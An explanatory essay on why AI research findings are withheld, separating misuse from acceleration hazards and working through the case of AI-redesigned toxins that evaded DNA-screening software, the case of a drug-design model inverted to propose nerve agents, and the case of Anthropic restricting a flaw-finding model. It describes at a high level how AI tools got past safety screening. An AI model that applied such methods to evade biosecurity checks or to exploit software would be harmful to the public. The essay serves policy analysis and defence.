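# Misuse and Acceleration as Separate Reasons to Withhold AI Findings

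## Two ways a published AI result can do harm

Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have a strong tradition of publishing their papers, code and sometimes whole trained models that anyone can download. Most of this is useful and harmless, but some published results can do harm, in two different ways. A result poses a *misuse hazard* if it could help someone carry out a specific harmful act, such as an attack with a toxin or on a computer system. It poses an *acceleration hazard* if it could speed up AI progress in general, so that very capable systems arrive before the safeguards for them are ready. Since 2019 companies and academics have withheld results for both reasons, and people who argue about those decisions often treat the two hazards as one, even though they require different precautions.

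### A recipe and a training trick

Suppose a university group studies the small industrial computers that open and close valves in water plants. The group finds a sequence of steps that gets a freely downloadable language model to produce a working attack on one common make of these computers, and it publishes the steps in a paper. A man with a grudge against his town reads the paper. He could not have devised the steps himself, but he can follow them. He carries out the attack, the plant stops treating its water, and people fall ill. One person caused this harm intentionally, within months of publication, and an investigator could trace it back to the paper. The group could have made the attack much harder by leaving the steps out.

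Suppose engineers at an AI company discover and publish a change to the training procedure that makes any large model 10% cheaper to train, with no loss of quality. Engineers at every other laboratory try it on a small model, then build it into their next large training run. *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a January 2025 essay by Dario Amodei, who runs the leading AI developer Anthropic, explains that more capable models are so valuable that companies spend efficiency gains on training better ones. So every laboratory's next model is slightly better than it would have been, and a capability that would have arrived in April arrives in March. People working on safeguards against it have a few weeks less, and an accident or an abuse happens that they would have prevented.

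Hundreds of people contribute to the harm in this second story, and none of them intend it. The harm may come years after the paper, or never, and no investigator could trace it to the trick. The step from faster progress to harm is also open to dispute, because the weeks saved bring the benefits of AI sooner too, and many people deny that faster progress is a harm at all.

### What it means to speed up AI progress

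According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the evidence on AI risks, three inputs drive progress at the frontier. *Compute* is the chips, software and infrastructure that developers use to train and run models. *Algorithms* are the methods that turn compute into performance. *Data* is what the models learn from. Training compute has grown about fivefold a year for the models that use the most of it, and *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the research group Epoch AI updated in November 2026, gives the same rate since 2020. The safety report estimates that algorithmic efficiency has improved roughly two to six times a year. Training datasets have grown about 2.5 times a year.

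Researchers use *effective compute* to measure better methods and more chips on one scale. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines it as the training compute a developer actually uses, multiplied by the efficiency gain from better software. If a new method reaches a given test score with half the compute, it doubles the developer's effective compute. Amodei calls such a gain a "compute multiplier" and reports that every frontier company regularly finds them, often small ones of about 1.2, sometimes about 2, and occasionally about 10. The invented trick has a multiplier of 1 divided by 0.9, or about 1.11, which is smaller than the small ones Amodei describes.

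This gives "speeding up progress" a definite meaning: a publication accelerates AI by the amount of time it brings forward each later level of capability. For a one-off multiplier the sum is short. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study from the research organisation RAND, put algorithmic gains at about threefold a year on top of the fivefold growth in compute, so effective compute grows about fifteenfold a year. The time gained is the logarithm of the multiplier divided by the logarithm of the yearly growth:

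ln(1.11) ÷ ln(15) ≈ 0.039 years, or about 14 days.

If every laboratory adopts the trick, and nobody would otherwise have found it, each later milestone arrives two weeks early. That figure depends on how fast software improves, which is poorly measured. Published estimates run from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. The Epoch AI essay gives a guess of around 10-fold, with an 80% range from 2-fold to 50-fold, and across that range the trick would bring milestones forward by 7 to 17 days.

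Published methods seem to have contributed much less than scale to the performance of the best language models. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) studied 809 models released between late 2022 and March 2025. They estimated how much of each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, came from compute, methods shared across the field, each company's own techniques and the particular model. Compute accounted for 80 to 90% of performance among the best models. Shared methods made compute 7.5 times as effective over the period, while the compute behind the top model grew about 5,000-fold. Methods mattered more for reaching lower scores. The compute that a major developer needed to reach one modest fixed score fell by a factor of 50, and shared and proprietary methods contributed about equally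 to such savings.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports experiments on which methods matter. It found that most innovations gave small gains, less than tenfold combined. The large gains came from a few changes that help more as compute grows, and so favour whoever has the most chips. The most important was the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The experiments were very small by industry standards, and Epoch AI objects that the headline figures extrapolate across five orders of magnitude. Existing estimates of software progress are also said to largely miss improvements made after the main training run, where much recent work has gone.

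With those reservations, a typical published trick advances the frontier by days, and a rare one like the transformer by far more. Efficiency gains also lower the price of existing capabilities, which can turn an acceleration hazard into a misuse hazard. Epoch AI describes a worrying case in which, soon after the leading models become good enough to help novices make biological weapons, novices could afford to train such models themselves.

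### Bostrom's categories

Much of the vocabulary for dangerous knowledge comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His *Information Hazards* (2011) defined an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm", and sorted these hazards in two ways.

One way to classify hazardous information is by its form. A *data hazard* comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An *idea hazard* comes from a general idea, even without the details. The idea alone may be enough to guide a well-prepared developer, and sometimes merely showing that something is possible, as the first nuclear bomb did, makes others more likely to try to copy it.

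Bostrom also classifies information hazards by the kind of harm they cause. An *enemy hazard* arises when information makes an enemy or potential enemy stronger and so more threatening. A *competitiveness hazard* arises when information strengthens a competitor, who need not be hostile. His example is a rival job applicant who knew more, and trade secrets also fall in this category. A *development hazard* arises when progress in a field creates capabilities with bad consequences, "independently of any particular extant competitive context". His main example is the physics that led to the atomic bomb, but he also includes medical and farming advances that cut infant mortality, because of the risk of overpopulation. He notes that a development can carry this risk and still be well worth pursuing.

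Misuse and acceleration do not correspond to Bostrom's categories of enemy hazard and development hazard. His development hazards include technologies likely to cause a severe accident and those that lend themselves to "abuses by a wide range of individuals, groups, or states". The water-plant recipe could help anyone with a grudge, not just a particular enemy, so it is a development hazard, as is the training trick. Bostrom also uses acceleration reasoning when he discusses enemy hazard. He imagines a country far ahead in weapons whose secrets leak to its rivals faster the further ahead it gets. Advancing quickly may not extend its lead and may only bring both sides more destructive weapons sooner. Such a country might do best to advance as slowly as it can while keeping an acceptable lead.

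Bostrom calls the line between adversarial and development hazards "somewhat vague" and allows that one development can pose both. He separates them by whether a rival already exists. Misuse and acceleration differ in how the harm comes about. Someone deciding whether to publish needs to know this because it determines whom to keep the result from.

Later writers have tended to address only one of the two harms. The *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) of Conjecture, an AI safety company, covers only information that could hasten artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities or better. Its examples are code that trains networks faster, a technique that does so, and a theory that leads to such techniques. Conjecture even guards the fact that it uses a faster technique others have already published, since disclosing this might draw attention to the technique.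 In contrast, Shevlane and Dafoe's *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) analyses only deliberate misuse, leaving out accidents and the wider effects of a spreading technology, such as military instability or unemployment.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues discuss both misuse and acceleration. They argue that spreading a narrow insight can be good or bad depending on its subject, but they regard the net effect of broad capability improvements on society as highly contested. They also point to techniques for improving a model after its main training, which raise both concerns. These techniques are often cheap and simple, so they help every laboratory and also let a small team or a single person strengthen a model that anyone can download.

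### Three questions

For any particular result, three questions bring out which hazard is at work. The table gives the answers one would expect.

| | Misuse hazard | Acceleration hazard |
|---|---|---|
| **Who must not learn this?** | People who would do harm and could not work it out themselves | Any laboratory that can train large models, whatever its intentions |
| **What would happen if the finders withheld it?** | Expert attackers may find another route; unskilled ones mostly would not | Other laboratories soon find it or something as good, and the finders may go on using it |
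| **How long does withholding help?** | Until a defence is in place, or as long as the secret holds if there is no defence | Until others find it, and only if somebody uses the time |

On misuse, Shevlane and Dafoe observe that publication most helps attackers in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply a finding but not to discover it. They are a small part of any readership and the rest are safe to tell, so the finders can use *vetted access*, sharing a result only with people whose identity and purpose they have checked. Different people can act on a finding that speeds up AI development, such as a training trick. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a stolen training recipe is of little use to anyone without the compute, data and engineers to carry it out, though such a person could sell it to someone who has them. The dangerous readers are therefore respectable researchers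 at well-funded laboratories, and checking their purposes would exclude hardly any of them.

The alternative is to tell almost nobody. Conjecture argues for this by calculating how likely a group is to keep a secret. If each of 30 people keeps it with a probability of 99%, the chance that all of them do is 74%. At 95% each, the chance is 21%, and at 90% it is only 4%. The calculation crudely assumes that people leak independently of one another, but it explains why the company shares information on a "need to know" basis even among its own staff.

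The second question is about the *counterfactual*, meaning what would have happened without publication. This includes *rediscovery*, when somebody else finds the withheld result independently. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) describes the counterfactual mathematically for the release of AI models, but the same arithmetic suits findings. Suppose that members of each group shut out from a capability get an adequate substitute some other way at a constant yearly rate λ. After t years, the share of the group still without a substitute is e^(−λt), which is also how much publication would still add for that group.

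Under Commey's baseline rates, sophisticated attackers (λ = 0.95) would get a finding without publication in a little over a year on average, and ordinary defenders (λ = 0.70) in about 17 months. After one year, publishing it would still give those attackers 39% of its full value and defenders 50%. Opportunists with no other route would gain nearly all of it. Withholding can therefore delay defenders longer than the sophisticated attackers it targets, while still doing much to stop amateurs. The rates are assumptions, and Commey finds that the best policy changes with them. But the model does show the need to ask, for each group separately, whether it would have got the finding anyway.

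Amateurs could not use the training trick, and every organization that could use it employs researchers who are looking for the same kind of thing. If laboratories would find it on their own after six months on average (λ = 2, again an assumption), only about 14% would still lack it a year later. Averaged over all the laboratories, the two weeks of acceleration would have shrunk to about two days.

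Shevlane and Dafoe argue that researchers judging the risk of misuse should consider whether attackers could discover a method themselves or share it with one another, but should disregard the prospect that another group will publish it. Researchers should instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. If each group publishes because the others would, nobody ever holds anything back, even where all of them would prefer that everyone did. But a group that holds back alone bears the whole burden of restraint, and changes very little if the others follow no common rule. In *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019) write that supporters of openness and supporters of caution disagree about whether holding back alone makes a difference, and add that even a delay may matter if people use it to build defences.

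The field-wide question matters even more for acceleration, which Shevlane and Dafoe did not discuss. A single trick that gives a 10% gain makes little difference, but about ten of them in a year would account for the whole threefold gain from better algorithms. If laboratories weigh each trick separately, they will all find the harm negligible every time.

A company that withholds a training trick can still use it to train its next model, whereas a group that withholds an attack recipe normally has no use for it. Withholding the trick therefore slows only the company's rivals, and if the company is already in front, the frontier moves just as quickly.

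The third question is about *lead time*, the period between a result becoming known to its finders and becoming known to others. With misuse, the value of the lead depends on whether a defence exists. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast software flaws with a method, published by a researcher in 2003, for working out a building's master key from a single ordinary key. A software maker can often repair a flaw within weeks and update users' machines over the internet, so a few weeks' notice is very valuable. The only complete remedy for the master-key method was to replace the locks with a system that had no master key, which is costly for a hotel or an office block, so a few weeks' notice would help almost not at all. Where no defence removes the danger, the result poses what one can call a *persistent harm*, and the argument for withholding it does not expire.

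A training trick has a shorter useful life. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think its "shelf life" can last anywhere from weeks to years, ending when something better replaces the method or someone else finds it. *How useful is the information you get*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, suggests the shorter end of that range. The group judges that companies hold few important algorithmic secrets, because models with downloadable weights stay fairly close behind closed ones despite less compute and worse data. This evidence is indirect, since the developers of those models may be learning from the closed models as well as from their own research. The lead improves safety only if somebody uses the time for safety work.

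### When secrecy also pays

Bostrom warns that policies restricting information have historically "often served special interests", and cites Arthur Kantrowitz's argument that people whose status rests on access to secrets will tend to see danger in publication. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) also cautioned against using fears of misuse as an excuse for secrecy, observing that AI researchers who withheld results usually did so for intellectual property reasons. Whittlestone and Ovadya wanted established procedures for publication decisions, partly to prevent laboratories from using misuse as an excuse.

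The warning has more force against the acceleration argument, because keeping a training method secret protects a company's lead over competitors, while keeping an attack recipe secret earns it little. Secrecy is the ordinary commercial response to a competitiveness hazard, so an outsider who sees only that a company hasn't published cannot tell whether its motive was safety or commercial advantage. The company would give stronger evidence of a safety motive if it also declined to use the method or let independent reviewers judge the decision.

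Review of disclosure decisions can favor secrecy. Under its 2022 policy, Conjecture intended to seek a strong majority among trusted outsiders before making a private project public. A request to make a new project secret needed no such approval. It was accepted by default, and a coordinator who wanted to refuse it had to justify the refusal.

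## A protein-design study shared only with vetted researchers

In October 2025, *Science* published a study of a gap in the defences against biological attack but left out some of the evidence, which readers must apply to see. The study could have helped someone obtain a toxin, which made it a misuse hazard, but it posed little or no acceleration hazard because nothing in it would make AI models better or cheaper to train.

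### How redesigned toxins passed the screening

A protein is a chain of chemical units called amino acids. Their order determines the shape the chain folds into, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Scientists who want to make a new protein usually order the DNA for it from a synthesis company, which ships it within days. Since about 2010, the leading companies have checked both the customer and the sequence before filling an order. Their software mostly looks for similarity to known toxins and pathogens.

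AI design tools weaken that check because they can propose a new sequence that should fold into nearly the same shape as an existing protein. In autumn 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, needed a case study for a workshop on AI and biosecurity, so he asked his colleague Bruce Wittmann whether freely available tools could disguise a toxin this way. Wittmann generated thousands of variants of the poison ricin, and two large DNA suppliers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, tested them against their screening systems. The variants went undetected, according to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*. Jacob Beal, whose team at RTX BBN Technologies makes screening software, ran 10,000 variants through it and caught almost none, he told MIT's student newspaper, The Tech (*Preventing the next bioweapon*, 2025).

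*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) reports the full study, which went beyond ricin to 72 proteins: 62 toxins that export controls or similar rules cover, and 10 viral proteins. The researchers generated between a few hundred and a couple of thousand variants of each, about 70,000 in all. They did not make any of the variants in a laboratory. They predicted each variant's structure by computer and scored it on the confidence of the prediction and on how closely the structure matched the original. Variants with high scores on both were the most likely to work, so they were the most important for the software to catch.

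Before the repair, the screening tools differed greatly. Some flagged barely any of the most likely variants, Wittmann said on a Microsoft Research podcast. The software makers then changed what their tools look for. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, preprint, December 2024) gives a mean detection rate across the tools of 97% for those variants after the repair, which leaves about 3% undetected.

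A variant that passes the screening may still be harmless. Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*, tested this with harmless proteins as stand-ins for dangerous ones. They concluded that design tools could not yet reliably rewrite a protein so that it both kept its activity and escaped detection, and that checking the results took considerable time, skill and money. The *Science* study therefore exposed a weakness in one safeguard, but an attacker would still have had to get past others.

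The barrier also needs regular updating. When the study appeared, James Diggans, who runs biosecurity policy at Twist, pointed out that its design tools were already two years old, and he wanted someone to repeat the exercise every six months. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Horvitz, 2026) reports a harder test, in which four repaired tools had to recognise redesigned proteins from short fragments. Two did so robustly, going beyond what the US government's screening framework requests, and the other two improved after an upgrade. Horvitz still calls for other kinds of screening, because methods that rely on similarity to known sequences will struggle as designs move further from anything in nature.

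### What the public version leaves out

Horvitz first showed the ricin result to people at the workshop. One of them, Greg McKelvey, then the biosecurity lead at the US National Security Council, advised him not to distribute the paper. The team borrowed a practice from computer security, where researchers often keep a new flaw confidential until a repair is ready. In July 2024, with the repairs working, they told members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium about the flaw and where to get the updated software. The consortium is an association of more than 40 companies and organisations. The public preprint followed five months later.

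Horvitz's group also had to decide how much to publish. Some of the experts and officials they consulted wanted everything published so that others could build on it, and some wanted very little published. The first version submitted to *Science* failed because the journal found it too vague to reproduce. The team then proposed that a third party hold the sensitive material and decide, request by request, who could see it. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit, took on the job. Horvitz writes in Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* that, as far as the team knows, no leading journal had formally endorsed such an arrangement before.

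Tessa Alexanian, IBBIS's technical lead and a co-author, explained that the team decided what to restrict by asking whether putting each piece of data online would make an attack any easier for someone who could already download the design tools. This let them publish much more than they had in the preprint. They sorted the restricted data into three tiers.

| Restricted material | What it would save an attacker |
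|---|---|
| The redesigned protein sequences | Setting up the design tools |
| The sequences, with a record of whether the screening flagged each one | Finding out which designs get through |
| The code that produced and tested them | Building the whole process |

Applicants give their identity, affiliation and intended use, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request. Successful applicants sign an agreement with non-disclosure terms. Alexanian says the committee presumes that a request should succeed and looks for reasons to refuse it. An affiliation with a recognisable institution helps, but an applicant without one can explain why. Rejected applicants receive the reasons and can dispute them. Microsoft endowed the scheme to run indefinitely, with provisions for releasing the material once the risk subsides and for another organisation to take over if IBBIS closes.

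Non-disclosure agreements do not stop every leak. If IBBIS admits 100 people and each has a 99% chance of keeping the material private, the chance that all of them do is only 37%, by the same arithmetic Conjecture applies to its own secrets. Dividing the material into tiers helps, because a researcher who needs only the sequences never receives the code.

### Why vetting suits a misuse hazard

Beal asked early in the project whom the team could safely tell. They reasoned that anyone able to repeat the experiment within a few hours was close enough to the problem to include, and Beal saw "no point in trying to erect a door behind them." Withholding hinders people who want a toxin but lack the skill to design one, and very few of the paper's readers fit that description. A skilled protein designer with bad intentions can run the same free tools anyway.

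The people who need the details are easy to tell apart from these attackers because they work for screening-software makers, DNA companies and biosecurity laboratories, and can name an employer and a purpose. IBBIS could model its vetting on the checks DNA companies already run on their customers. Vetting could not sort the readers of a training method this way.

The restrictions barely hinder defenders. Companies got the repaired software without applying to IBBIS, and most protein designers have no use for a list of disguised toxins. In January 2024, Baker and Church argued in *Protein design meets biosecurity* that funders, publishers and policymakers should discourage scientists from using biosecurity as an excuse for not sharing new methods. David Baker, who won a Nobel Prize for protein design that year, had helped organise the workshop where the ricin result first appeared. The *Science*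 study is mostly consistent with that principle, since the design tools remain public and the restrictions cover the team's assembled code and what it produced from dangerous proteins.

The companies repaired their software within two weeks, Wittmann recalled, but the team then spent 18 months to two years working out what to withhold and how to publish. At a workshop of the US National Academies, Diggans blamed the delay on the lack of a shared vocabulary and formal norms for deciding what counts as a significant information hazard. IBBIS hopes that later teams can reuse the scheme and finish sooner.

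Vetting would also do much more harm if it covered material that many honest researchers need urgently. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a blog post from the University of Virginia, considers a proposal to restrict access to the most dangerous pathogen data. Early in the pandemic, that rule might have covered studies of how mutations helped the coronavirus enter cells and escape antibodies. Vaccine and drug developers around the world wanted those results quickly. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security nonprofit, describes a similar overlap in software: a tool that predicts how readily a new virus spreads can guide vaccine design and could also help someone design a worse virus. A committee can handle a few requests for one study's data, but the same procedure would badly slow defenders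 if every laboratory working on an outbreak had to go through it.

### A warning about chemical weapons

Vetted access protects details but works less well when the main hazard is an idea. In 2021 the Swiss government's Spiez Laboratory invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small company in North Carolina, to speak about the misuse of drug-discovery AI at its conference on chemical and biological weapons. The company's model proposed new drug molecules, rewarding those likely to act on a disease target and penalising those likely to be toxic. For the talk, its scientists reversed the penalty so that the model rewarded toxicity instead.

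In less than six hours the model proposed 40,000 molecules that met the researchers' threshold. They included the nerve agent VX, other known chemical weapons, and new molecules with a higher predicted toxicity. Fabio Urbina, the company's chief executive Sean Ekins and two experts on weapons policy described the result in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2022. The company made none of the molecules, and Ekins concedes in *Why did we publish on Dual Use of AI?* that the researchers did not check whether a chemist could make some of the other proposed molecules.

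The article explained the reversal, how long it took and how many molecules resulted. It also said that the model resembled open-source software and was trained on a public database. The researchers withheld the molecules and the details of the method, though the journal's reviewers could see the method details. According to Ekins's slides, *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, Spiez Laboratory approved the text before submission, and the editor and reviewers then cut details that the researchers had left in after censoring it themselves. After the researchers had spent five months being cautious, the journal accidentally released the article before telling them.

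The article's central idea fits in one sentence, and only withholding the whole article could have hidden it. Newspapers and broadcasters repeated it around the world. People wrote to the company asking for the molecules, which it refused to share. The attention also reached the people the authors wanted to warn. The authors briefed the White House science office, and the FBI called. In Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, co-author Filippa Lentzos said the work could be a useful starting point for policy.

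Researchers disagree about how much harm the idea could do. In *A different shade of grey*, von Csefalvay (2022) called the threat unreasonable and remarked that the world already has enough chemical warfare agents. This is a fair point about the known weapons in the model's output, since an attacker could have looked those up. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review, draws a narrower lesson from the case, that the hazard lies in how easily a drug-design model can be redirected, whether or not any particular molecule would have worked. Ekins himself later listed more engagement with the problem as a benefit of publishing, and in the same line asked whether it should have happened at all.

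Microsoft's team had a stronger case for publishing, because a DNA company that learned of their finding could install a repair the same week. No such repair existed for the idea of reversing a drug model's goal, so the 2022 article could only prompt rules and caution, and it left other researchers to decide how much more to publish. In an essay on biological information hazards, Crawford, Adamson and Ladish describe how this can go wrong when one researcher reports a vulnerability and is careful about methods, then another, who also means to prevent harm, publishes the specifics. A scheme like IBBIS's slightly reduces that risk, because researchers can request the specifics instead of working them out again and publishing them. Ekins and his co-authors moved in this direction in 2023 by recommending waiting lists and controlled online access for models that generate molecules.

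### Harm that no patch removes

The flaw in the screening software was temporary, but the danger from the toxins persists, because updating the software to recognise a disguised toxin does not make people resistant to it. When Urbina's model proposed VX, the researchers recognised it by comparing it with structures in public chemistry databases, which still list this twentieth-century weapon. Nobody can recall a published structure or sequence once others have copied it.

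Defences against biological agents also arrive slowly. Regulators first authorised Covid-19 vaccines about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome, which was a record, and most of the world waited longer for doses. Screening of DNA orders is further along than most defences, but incomplete. In *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, NTI describes a workable American system that applies only to federally funded science, and calls on Congress to cover the rest. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, from the biosecurity organisation Sentinel Bio, Monrad and colleagues (2026) set goals that by 2030 more than 80% of providers will screen both orders and customers, and 90% will correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests.

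They also want public disclosures to leave attackers unsure which providers might let an order through. This is a good reason for IBBIS to keep restricting access to the second tier even after the repairs. A record of which designs escaped detection would help attackers get past any company running old software, and the few designs that escaped the repaired tools would help them get past the companies that have updated. Software researchers commonly publish a flaw once users have had time to update, but IBBIS has no such date and will release its material only when the risk has fallen.

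### Do short timelines make withholding pointless?

AI timelines are forecasts of how soon AI will become capable enough to transform science and the economy. Someone who expects this within a few years might see little reason to withhold biological findings, because the danger from a persistent harm builds up over decades and the transformation would come first.

Suppose, for illustration, that publishing a finding adds a 0.1% chance of a serious attack each year. Over 30 years, this adds up to about 3%. If advanced AI brings strong defences after five years, or changes the world so much that the finding no longer matters, publication adds only 0.5% in total. Withholding the finding then prevents a sixth as much risk.

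The calculation assumes that the yearly chance stays the same. But the AI progress that shortens the period could also give more people the ability to use the finding, through better design tools and better advice on laboratory work. If the yearly chance rises to 0.6%, five years carry as much risk as thirty did:

1 − 0.994⁵ ≈ 1 − 0.999³⁰ ≈ 3%.

The same risk then falls in a sixth of the time, and delaying publication by one year prevents six times as much of it.

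Whether the yearly chance would rise that far depends largely on defences, many of which take a fixed amount of time however fast AI moves. Legislatures have to pass screening laws, and vaccine makers have to run trials and build factories. If AI gave unskilled people dangerous abilities in 2028 and DNA companies met Sentinel Bio's goals in 2030, the world would be exposed for two years. If those abilities came in 2035, screening would already be in place. Short timelines can therefore add risk as well as shorten the period it lasts. AI could also reduce some defensive delays, for example by designing vaccines faster, but it has less effect on trials and legislation.

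A better argument for the sceptic is that withholding a finding achieves little if an AI system can soon produce it for anyone who asks. If AI let amateurs rediscover findings at the rate Commey assumes for sophisticated attackers, publication after a year would give them only 39% of a finding's value, instead of nearly all of it. How quickly amateurs' rate rises depends partly on whether AI companies' safeguards stop their models from helping, and on what people can do with models they download and run themselves.

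Short timelines weaken the case for guarding the code IBBIS holds much more than the case for guarding the test results. An AI system that writes software well could reassemble the code from open-source parts and use it to generate similar sequences. It could not deduce which sequences a company's screening software had missed, because someone has to run the test to find that out.

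## Claude Mythos Preview: holding back a model that finds software flaws

Microsoft's team found one gap in one kind of software, and the companies repaired it within two weeks. In April 2026 Anthropic had thousands of gaps to deal with. Its new language model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find serious flaws in widely used programs and work out how to exploit them, nearly always without human guidance. Anthropic withheld the model from general release and offered it to organisations that would use it to repair software.

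### What Anthropic held back, and from whom

A software vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider do something its makers never intended, such as crashing a machine or taking control of it. Finding one in well-tested code used to take rare expertise. Anthropic reported in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that Claude Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another, 16 years old, was in a line of video-processing code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it. The maintainers repaired both before Anthropic described them. For many of the rest, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the full details. The hash reveals nothing now, but once a repair is out,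 anyone can check the details against it and confirm that Anthropic had them in April.

Anthropic argued that the skills that make the model so useful for repairing software would also speed up attacks if everyone had them. It expected other developers to build similar models soon, perhaps with less caution, and wanted defenders to start early. It hoped to offer models of this class to all its customers once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs, and it planned to try those safeguards first on a weaker model.

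Anthropic restricted the model by choice. Its *System Card* (2026) for the model rated catastrophic risks as low and stated that the company's rules for managing such risks, the Responsible Scaling Policy, did not require the restriction. Anthropic may also have given up less than it seemed to. The company's Logan Graham told the news site Axios that it had never formally planned to make this version generally available (*Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks*, 2026).

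The eleven outside launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. The terms limited use to cybersecurity work. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and a public report within 90 days, and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Anthropic could choose its defenders in advance because the people who maintain a program are the ones who can repair it, whereas IBBIS waits for researchers to apply for its toxin data.

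### When disclosure favours defenders

Shevlane and Dafoe offer a way to judge whether a disclosure helps attackers or defenders more. They ask whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway and whether they could use it, which depends on whether they notice and understand it and on how much else they need. Defensive knowledge can also help attackers, since the design of a detection system may show them how to evade it.

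The same questions apply to defenders, along with some that apply only to them. How many more people will look for a remedy once they know of the problem? Does an effective remedy exist? How much money and effort would it take to get it to everyone who needs it?

By this test, software flaws are usually worth disclosing. A patch, a corrected version of the code, usually removes the flaw completely and is easy to distribute. Attackers also have a good chance of finding a flaw themselves, because programs contain a constant supply of them and finding one is normally easier than making a scientific discovery. Telling the software maker first and the public later therefore protects users better than keeping a flaw secret for long. The opposite can be true of a dangerous virus. Scientists have no vaccine for HIV after decades of work, so instructions for making a virus like it would help an attacker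 and give doctors little to act on. This kind of persistent harm led the protein researchers to restrict their data with no fixed end date.

Shevlane and Dafoe wrote their paper partly to stop AI researchers from borrowing the disclosure habits of computer security. Most of the AI misuse they had in mind exploits people, as when criminals used an artificial voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone. No patch can stop people from identifying each other by voice. Mythos Preview is closer to the case they thought favourable to disclosure, because its misuse would target code, which can be patched.

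Publishing each flaw after its repair can be good policy even when releasing the model that found it is a bad idea. Once users install a patch, the details of the old flaw are nearly useless to an attacker, but the model can go on to find new ones. Shevlane and Dafoe also point out that ready-made attack code lets people with very little skill exploit a vulnerability. A model that writes such code on request extends this to every flaw it can find. The model becomes safer to release as defenders fix the flaws it can find, or as safeguards stop it from helping attackers.

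### How many flaws a few months can fix

By 22 May the partners and Anthropic had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to a progress report also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Anthropic's previous best model. Anthropic follows the software industry's usual practice of telling the public about a flaw 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if the patch comes sooner.

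The model found flaws much faster than maintainers patched them. Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and whose maintainers are often volunteers. The model rated 6,202 of the flaws it found as high or critical in severity. Outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, had checked 1,752 of these and found that 90.6% were real and 62.4% were high or critical. At that rate, the full list would contain nearly 3,900 serious flaws. Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 to the maintainers, who had patched 75. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

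In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier found the low number of patches suspicious, objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without seeing details, and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Anthropic plausibly explained the low number by saying that most of the 90-day periods were still running, some maintainers patch without announcing it, and many were overloaded. Withholding the details of unrepaired flaws is ordinary practice, but it leaves outsiders dependent on the company's own totals for months. Checks by outside firms offer some reassurance about the quality of the findings.

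Others argued about whom the partners could tell about the flaws they found. A flaw in a shared component affects every company that uses it, so a partner that finds one may need to warn others before a patch exists. According to Quartz (2026), the US congressman Josh Gottheimer argued in May that no contract should restrict an organisation from warning others about urgent cyber risks.

The lead time ends when unvetted people can run an equally capable model. Open-weight models set this limit, because a developer cannot refuse a user who has already downloaded the model. On 16 October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put their lag behind closed models in cybersecurity at six to seven months. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had measured four to seven months in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on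 Cyber?* A lag of four to seven months from the April announcement would bring open-weight models level with Mythos Preview between early August and early November 2026. These are typical gaps, though, and Mythos Preview was an unusually large jump, so matching it could take longer.

Fixing a single flaw takes about two months, with two weeks for a patch and 45 days for users to install it. Six and a half months is plenty of time for that, but far too little for the whole backlog. Even if all 75 patches came after the April announcement, maintainers were fixing about 12 serious flaws a week. At that pace they would fix about 330 in six and a half months and need more than six years to fix all 3,900. Anthropic expected many more patches soon, so the real pace was probably faster, but maintainers would have had to fix more than 120 a week to clear the list before open-weight models caught up.

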